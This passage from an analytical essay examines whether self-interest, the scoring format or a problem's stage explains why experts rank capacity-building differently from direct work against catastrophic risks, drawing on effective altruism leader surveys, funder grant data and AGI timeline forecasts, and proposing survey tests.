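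Two other panels rated the use of spinal manipulation, and the panel from a single discipline was more likely to call it appropriate than the panel from several. Neither comparison shows who was right. Surgeons may overrate surgery because they perform it, or other doctors may underrate it because they see fewer of the patients who recover.

In the medical school experiment, Boudreau and colleagues compared the ranking by each proposal's closest experts with the ranking by all its evaluators. On average, a proposal's position differed by about 32 places out of 150 between the two rankings. Replacing generalists with specialists can therefore change a list of priorities substantially, even if nobody has a stake in the result.

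One partial remedy is to report each group's average separately and then give the groups equal weight. In the invented panel of eight researchers and two organisers, this would remove the whole 0.6-point gap. But it would give each organiser four times as much influence as each researcher, which is hard to justify if the researchers know more about the question. It also cannot correct an error that both groups share.

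### Critics within the field

Some specialists think their own community favours the wrong kind of work. Nine experts on policy for global catastrophic risks gave interviews for a project on feeding people after a disaster that cools the climate, such as a nuclear war. They typically thought that effective altruist organisations overvalued academic research relative to advocacy. In their view, research could improve what advocates ask for but had little effect on whether governments agreed, and the main obstacle was politicians' unwillingness to engage with the subject.

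All nine interviewees had some interest in effective altruism, so their complaints are not those of outsiders. But policy experts may also overrate policy work, and either expertise or self-interest would lead them to favor it. The interviews therefore show that specialists disagree with the priorities they see around them, but not which side is biased.

A related survey asked what an advocacy team equivalent to ten full-time workers could achieve. Six of the seven respondents gave at least a 10% chance of a policy breakthrough in their country, including three who gave more than 50%. The seventh gave about 5%. If such a team costs $1 million, the expected cost of a breakthrough is $10 million at 10% and $2 million at 50%. That is cheap compared with most of the programmes in the cost-effectiveness studies, although a breakthrough could mean anything from a new committee to a funded plan.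 Unlike priority scores, these forecasts could later be checked against what happened.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue more broadly that research on existential risk relies too heavily on a set of uncommon beliefs, including that the future should contain as much well-being as possible and that humanity should develop into something more advanced. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires provide much of its money. In an earlier version, written while they themselves worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, Cremer and Kemp (2021) reported that Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, though they warned that not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk.

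Cremer and Kemp's criticism of how the field ranks dangers is similar to the worry about vivid effects. Ord and others separate direct risks, such as AI, from indirect risk factors that make other catastrophes more likely, and give priority to the direct ones. Cremer and Kemp reply that this distinction depends on speculation about how a danger might kill everyone, so AI ranks above climate change partly because people can tell a more complete story about it, despite having much less data. They conclude that such rankings will partly reflect researchers' preferences and imagination. They would prefer to ask how much any process adds to overall risk, including through society's weaknesses. This approach would give more credit to work that makes societies resilient.

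A defender of the field could answer that anyone who cares most about extinction can reasonably separate events that might end humanity from those that could not. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and say the deeper disagreement is about which futures are worth protecting. Their examples are also more about which dangers to study than about what kind of work to fund, and someone could rank AI above climate change and still spend the whole budget on training people.

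The field's own record also makes it harder to explain the gap with this criticism. Cremer and Kemp trace the approach they reject to Bostrom's early papers, but Bostrom thought building capacity for later risks was more important than mitigating today's small ones. The field's narrow membership may well have distorted its rankings, but it did not consistently push them towards direct interventions.

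### A test for bias

If self-interest distorts the scores, people's jobs should predict their answers even after an analyst allows for their beliefs about risk and timing. Those beliefs matter because somebody who expects AGI by 2030 has a good reason to prefer quick work, whatever their job. For each respondent, the analyst would estimate:

capacity score − direct score = a + b × job + c × estimated risk + d × expected date + error

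Here job is 1 for people who do capacity-building and 0 for people who do direct work. The coefficient b is the extra preference for capacity-building among people who do it, compared with direct workers with the same beliefs about risk and dates. If self-interest shapes people's preferences, b should be positive. If b is close to zero, self-interest probably has little effect, but the whole sample could still share a bias.

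The surveys described earlier each lack something that the test needs:

| Survey | What would help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 summit | Each person's estimates of risk and dates | Options that clearly separate the two kinds of work |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Separate scores for importance and tractability | Training and governance, and a way to tell whose own work each area was |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | Answers on 53 goals, and estimates of dates | Unrestricted public results |
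| Uuk and colleagues | Respondents' employment sectors | Measures outside AI companies |
| Saeri and colleagues | A large panel | Separate ratings for different measures |

The published results therefore cannot be used for this test. The restricted Rethink Priorities data may come closest to allowing it, if the answers include enough about respondents' jobs and someone sorts the 53 goals into capacity-building and direct interventions.

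A new survey would also need enough respondents. If the difference between each person's two scores has a standard deviation of one point, a survey of 59 people, divided evenly between the two kinds of job, would have a good chance of detecting a job effect only if the effect were about 0.7 points or more. With 272 people, that threshold falls to about 0.35 points. A survey the size of the summit's could easily miss a bias large enough to change the order of two closely ranked objectives.

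Even a clear link between job and score would not prove bias, because people choose jobs they think matter. Suppose half of a group sincerely believes capacity-building deserves one point more than direct work, and the other half believes the reverse. If 80% of each half take a job that matches their belief, capacity-builders and direct workers will each favour their own kind of work by 0.6 points on average. The two groups' scores will then differ by 1.2 points, although nobody's job has influenced their answer. Allowing for beliefs about risk and dates would remove only part of this difference, since people also choose jobs based on their beliefs about politics, institutions or their own talents.

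Adjusting for the date by which people expect AGI can also hide a real bias. Working at an AI safety organisation might convince someone that AGI is near, which would make direct research look more urgent. An analyst who holds the expected date fixed will not count that influence as an effect of the job.

Following people over time would be more informative. Researchers could ask applicants to a research fellowship to score both kinds of work before they learn whether they got in, and again two years later. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should start with similar beliefs, so a later difference would probably come from the fellowship or the jobs it led to. Some of that difference could still come from learning rather than bias, since fellows find out things about research that other applicants do not.

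Bias from the scoring form is much easier to test. Organisers could randomly give half of a panel a form with one row for each danger, and ask the other half to score each objective's effect on total risk. If capacity-building scored higher on the second form, the difference would show how much the form affects scores, whatever jobs the experts have. Organisers could similarly test the appeal of vivid effects by describing a training programme to half of the panel in general terms and to the other half through one graduate who helps stop an outbreak. To test for selection bias, they would have to ask the same questions of people outside the usual pool of experts.

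Li could separate knowledge from favouritism because the quality of an application later became partly visible. Nobody can check scores against existential risk itself in this way, but experts could forecast nearer outcomes, such as how many graduates of a course will still work in biosecurity after three years or whether a parliament will pass a screening law. Organisers' high scores for capacity-building deserve extra weight if their forecasts are more accurate than other people's, and less weight if organisers are too optimistic only about their own kind of programme.

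## Whether the stage of the problem explains the gap

Unbiased experts could also change their rankings over time, because the best use of money depends on how far work against a danger has progressed. If this explains the gap, capacity-building should score higher when a danger is distant, poorly understood and has few people working on it. Direct work should score higher as the danger approaches, researchers understand it better and more people work on it. Ord recommended roughly this sequence in 2014. People who expect transformative AI soon should also favour direct work more than people who expect it later.

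The three conditions may not all change together. For example, AI might come sooner than expected while researchers still have little idea how to make it safe. The shorter wait would then favour direct work, but the poor understanding would favour capacity-building.

### Leaders' answers since 2017

Effective altruism has the longest series of surveys on this question. Organisers of its leaders' meetings have repeatedly asked attendees how to divide resources, including how much should go to community building and to research on which causes matter most.

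| Year | Respondents | What they compared | Result for capacity-building | Change or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | Value of a donation to each of four funds | Community fund equal to long-term future fund at the median | Many respondents were community builders |
| 2018 | 37 | The same four funds | Long-term future fund 1.6 times as cost-effective | Some respondents changed |
| 2019 | 33 | Shares of money, labour and influence for a list of causes | About 11% for community-building, 9% for research on priorities | New question |
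| 2023 | 41 | Shares for direct work, community- and field-building, and research on priorities | 23.5% for community- and field-building, 8.3% for research on priorities | Three broad options instead of a list |
| 2024 | 25 | Shares of money for a list of causes | 10.2% for community-building, about 5.5% for research on priorities | Organisers chose attendees for a focus on branding and funding |

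Not everyone answered every question. The 11% for 2019 is the 20.3% for both kinds of capacity-building minus the share for research on priorities. A survey also took place in 2020, but *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core* describes its results as unpublished.

The first two surveys used the same question, and the answers moved in the predicted direction. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), the long-term future fund received 11.75 votes for the most cost-effective fund and the community fund received 6.75, with ties split. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the long-term future fund received 18 votes and the community fund received 7.

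But the surveys took place only ten months apart, too short a time for the danger or the field to have changed much. The 2018 result also depended on who answered, as the median respondent rated the two funds as equally cost-effective when 80,000 Hours included staff from organisations working on global poverty and animal welfare. The funds are also imperfect stand-ins for the two kinds of work, since a fund for the long-term future can pay for training as well as research.

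Respondents at the same meetings named the skills that the community and their own organisations would need over the next five years. Movement-building and public speaking received 22 mentions in 2017 and 13 in 2018. The count, adjusted for the different numbers of respondents and answers, rose by six in 2019. A steady move from capacity-building to direct work would not produce this fall and recovery.

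The apparent drop in capacity-building's share, from 23.5% in 2023 to 10.2% in 2024, probably comes mostly from a change in the question. In 2023, a training course in AI safety counted as field-building. In 2024, the list had separate entries for AI and for building effective altruism and related communities, so a respondent could reasonably put the same course under AI. The 2024 respondents gave AI and biosecurity a combined 35%. If they wanted about 13 of those 35 percentage points to go to training and other field-building, their total for capacity-building would match the 2023 figure.

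The 2019 and 2024 questions are easier to compare because both used a list of causes. Community-building received about 11% in 2019 and 10% in 2024, and AI safety received similar shares in both years. The AI safety field grew rapidly in that time, so the stage explanation predicts a clearer fall in community-building's share. But the surveys had 33 and 25 respondents, so they could easily have missed a real fall of a few percentage points.

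Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* shows research on priorities falling from 9.4% in 2019 to 5.5% in 2024. This fits the prediction, since choosing a direction should matter most early on. But the 2019 respondents included six people from two Oxford research institutes, while the 2024 meeting focused on communications and funding. The 2019 question also covered people's labour and influence, while the 2024 question covered only money.

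Respondents in 2024 gave capacity-building a low share of the budget, but they may still have considered recruitment important. On average, they said the community would need just over $2 million to make up for losing a recruit as promising as a typical junior hire. Rethink Priorities points out that, at that value, a project bringing in one such person a year would seem to justify a $2 million annual budget. Respondents found these questions difficult, and a few very high answers can raise an average considerably. Still, the same people can seem less enthusiastic about capacity-building when they divide a budget than when they price a recruit.

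### What a major funder paid for

Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) account of its AI grants fits the stage explanation well. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that when the foundation began funding AI safety over a decade ago, it mainly supported talent pipelines and early research centres because the field was so small. The field lacked both talent and a clear strategy. The foundation's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

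By early 2025, Coefficient Giving thought that more capable AI models had made safety experiments more tractable, and that the field no longer lacked useful lines of research. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The foundation's total giving grew by a little over half, so the share going to technical AI safety roughly doubled.

The foundation wrote this account itself, after the field had grown. The larger sum for technical research also doesn't measure the share that went to capacity-building, because a research grant can train a doctoral student. The foundation still described a shortage of talent in 2025.

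Its grants for capacity-building against global catastrophic risks tripled from 2021 to 2022, then fell in 2023 to twice the 2021 level. Someone at another fund disputed many statements in *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, which covers this period, and gave examples about how funds assess grants. Even if the totals are right, the increase in 2022 could reflect the money available more than the stage of the problem. The FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, entered the field that year and disappeared when the exchange collapsed in November.

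A comment under *Historical EA funding data (2025)* covers a slightly later period, comparing 2024 with 2022 across several funders. Grants for building and advising the community fell by 21% and grants for longtermist causes fell by 13%, so capacity-building's share of the two shrank slightly. A rough estimate for 2019 puts spending at $26 million for the community and $116 million for longtermist causes, which gives the community 18% of the combined total. If its share was still 18% in 2022, these declines would have reduced it to about 17% by 2024.

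These figures cannot provide a reliable yearly series for Coefficient Giving. According to a comment on the same data, the organization's public database may be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. *Historical EA funding data* adds estimates of unpublished grants for 2024 and 2025, but warns that this makes those years hard to compare with earlier ones.

The categories changed as well. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page, the team was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Searching for "capacity" would miss its older grants, and counting only grants to effective altruist groups might miss newer training programmes. To build a consistent series, someone would have to classify every grant by what the money paid for, including training funded through research grants.

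### Expected dates and priorities

The second prediction concerns differences between people at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction.

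The experts' date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. A person whose views matched the group's medians would put the probability of AGI at about 40% by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. The median among attendees at the 2026 summit was 2033.

The two groups forecast different milestones. The panel's AGI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The summit's milestone was automating more than 90% of jobs, including physical work. Some attendees said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone, by one to three years in one case. Including physical work in the summit's milestone therefore narrows the gap between the groups' forecasts, but the panel's requirement that AGI succeed in every occupation widens it.

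The panel may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open. A funder who plans around 2050 risks overrating programmes that take many years to produce results.

The results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights from this survey do not address how to divide money between direct work and capacity-building, and the summit survey's split by timelines does not separate the two. The summit's overall ranking fits the prediction badly, because a group that expected early dates put advocacy well ahead of technical research. A defender of the stage explanation could reply that advocacy can work quickly and that fewer people do it.

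Changes in when people expect AGI could provide a better test. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026 (2026)* tracks published forecasts by several people. The forecast dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, then later in 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If expected dates drive priorities, capacity-building should have gained priority in 2025 and lost it in 2026.

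Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research more than tripled in 2025, while those forecasts were moving later. This suggests that how well the problem is understood can matter more than a small change in the expected date. It doesn't refute the stage explanation, because the foundation was responding to better research opportunities, and a grant can come months after the decision to make it.

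Recent progress also made Berger take early dates for AI's arrival more seriously, and the foundation began building a team to respond quickly if AI arrives soon. Yet Coefficient Giving still wanted to help create organisations that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, and would accept little growth in its AI grants in 2026 if that helped. Early dates seem to have shortened how long it would wait for results more than they reduced its interest in new capacity.

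Impatience doesn't always come from fear that AI is near, either. In 2017, the median organisation in the leaders' survey valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. At that rate, a project that has results after ten years must achieve about 3.7 times as much as one that has them immediately. Some of the highest rates came from young organisations that could run out of money. The same group still rated the community fund as highly as the long-term future fund.

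### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

Another test is to compare dangers, since the work against them has reached different stages. Asteroids are the best understood of the three. Astronomers can calculate the paths of those they have found, and the Dimorphos test showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit. The obvious next steps, finding more objects and preparing to deflect any that threaten Earth, are both direct interventions.

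Engineered pandemics are harder to predict, but biosecurity can draw on long experience with natural diseases. Coefficient Giving describes a plan for avoiding engineered biological catastrophes with four parts:

- protective equipment, such as reusable respirators
- buildings and infrastructure that are harder for pathogens to spread through
- detection systems that work without knowing the pathogen in advance
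- rapid development of medical countermeasures.

All four act mainly on one kind of danger. The plan would need trained people and capable institutions, but the foundation describes it by the protection they would provide. The foundation's early AI programme, by contrast, consisted mostly of finding people and giving them freedom to explore.

| Danger | Nearness | Understanding | People working on it | Main work in these examples |
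|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | A large impact soon is very unlikely | Good | A small specialist field | Direct |
| Engineered pandemics | Possible now, but uncertain | Partial, with much knowledge from natural diseases | Few specialists, within a large field of public health | Mostly direct |
| AI, around 2015 | Most experts expected it to be decades away | Poor | Very few | Capacity-building |
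| AI, in 2025–26 | Many specialists expect it within about ten years | Partial | More than a thousand | Both, with rapid growth in technical research |

The pattern supports the part of the explanation about understanding. It gives less support to the part about nearness, because asteroid work is mostly direct even though a large impact is very unlikely in the next few decades. If a scorer can decide after the fact that understanding counted more for asteroids and nearness counted more for AI, the stage explanation can fit almost any result. A proper test would require setting the importance of each condition before looking at the scores.

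The dangers also differ in ways unrelated to stage. A space agency can deflect an asteroid without changing how thousands of companies behave, while AI safety may depend on competing companies and governments adopting the same safeguards. AI safety could therefore need more political capacity even after researchers understand the technical problem well. Four examples are too few to separate such differences from the effect of stage, especially as two concern AI and much of the evidence comes from one foundation.

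### Other reasons for the same changes

Changes in who answers can look like changes of opinion. Suppose community builders want to spend 30% of the budget on capacity-building and researchers want to spend 10%. At a meeting with equal numbers of each, the average answer will be 20%. If a fifth of the people at the next meeting are community builders and the rest are researchers, the average will be 14%, although nobody has changed their mind.

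People may also leave because they disagree. *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core* found that the leaders' 2019 answers were fairly close to those of about 450 highly engaged members of effective altruism. Commenters objected that members with other priorities might have become less involved. The author replied that survey data showed many members switching causes, and reported personally knowing more people who had changed their views than people who had left. Departures and changes of mind would both make the remaining group's answers more alike, but only a change of mind would count as a response to new evidence.

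Self-interest alone does not explain the series well. *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 (2024)* describes the 39 attendees as people leading community-building organisations and projects. They had an obvious interest in more money for that work, but the survey respondents among them gave it only 10.2%. In 2019, 28% of the highly engaged members named community-building or research on priorities as the top cause, while the leaders gave the two 20% of resources. The questions differ, but the comparison does not suggest that leaders especially favoured funding their own kind of work.

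Budget size is another possible explanation for the gap. Coefficient Giving (2024) reports that several turbulent years led it to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks. A larger budget can make capacity-building more valuable at any stage, because the foundation soon runs out of organisations that can spend the extra money well. It can also increase spending on direct work if good projects are waiting for funds. Grant totals alone are not enough to tell which happened.

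Stage and bias can also push scores in the same direction. A new field needs organisers to recruit its first researchers, and at that stage organisers make up a large part of any survey. If recruitment succeeds, researchers become a larger share of the field. Average scores would then move towards direct work because the field had matured, and would move further if researchers favoured their own kind of work. Both explanations predict the same trend in the average, so separating them requires tracking how individuals' scores change.

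### A panel that could separate the explanations

The Forecasting Research Institute has shown that such a panel is feasible. It surveyed experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, and 264 of them answered both times. The experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 levels on a ten-level scale, but 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

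A panel on priorities could meet once a year and answer the same questions each time. Each member would divide an extra $100 million among a fixed list of direct and capacity-building objectives, with the costs and current spending stated. Members would also report their jobs, when they expect the danger to arise, how well they think researchers understand it and how many people they think work on it. Organisers would keep surveying members who left the field, so that departures were not mistaken for changes of mind.

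For each person, an analyst could then estimate:

change in capacity share = a + b × change in expected date + c × change in understanding + d × change in number of workers + e × change in job + error

The job variable has the same values as in the test for bias. If stage explains the gap, b should be positive, because a later date leaves more time for capacity to pay off, and c and d should be negative. If self-interest contributes, e should be positive. If someone always gives capacity-building ten extra points out of habit or loyalty, those points cancel out when the analyst subtracts one year's answer from the next. Constant biases like this therefore do not affect the test of stage, but the method cannot measure them.

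The number of people whose views change will limit how small a difference can be detected with the panel. In a panel of 264, the proportions above would give about 40 people who moved strongly in one direction and 29 in the other. If changes in the capacity share have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, comparing these two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about ten points or more.

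Organisers could learn more from the same panel by adding an experiment in which each member divides the money twice, in random order, once assuming AGI arrives in 2030 and once assuming it arrives in 2045. All 264 people would then contribute to the comparison, which could detect an average difference of about 2.6 points with the same standard deviation. Similar pairs of questions could vary the size of the field or how well researchers understand the danger while holding the date fixed.

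These answers would show how people think the date should affect priorities, but people might not follow them when they spend money. To check this, organisers could have someone who has not seen the funders' answers classify the funders' later grants, then compare the grants with the answers.

The panel should also divide money for asteroid defence between capacity-building and direct interventions. If members change their expected dates for AI but not their beliefs about asteroids, their asteroid answers can reveal a general change in funding preferences. For example, if the capacity share falls by ten points for AI and three for asteroids, about seven points of the fall are specific to AI. Some of those seven could still come from a new law or a large new donor, so the organisers would also need to record such events.

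Survey questions need particularly careful wording. *Introducing LEAP* presented the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting panel as a three-year project. After publishing it, the institute had to correct an error involving a question framed as a prediction of a later collective judgment. A panel on priorities should ask members how they themselves would prefer to divide the money, and organisers should test whether members understand the question before running the first survey. If organisers later find a better wording, they can give each version to a random half of the panel for one year, so that they don't mistake the effect of the wording for a change in priorities.
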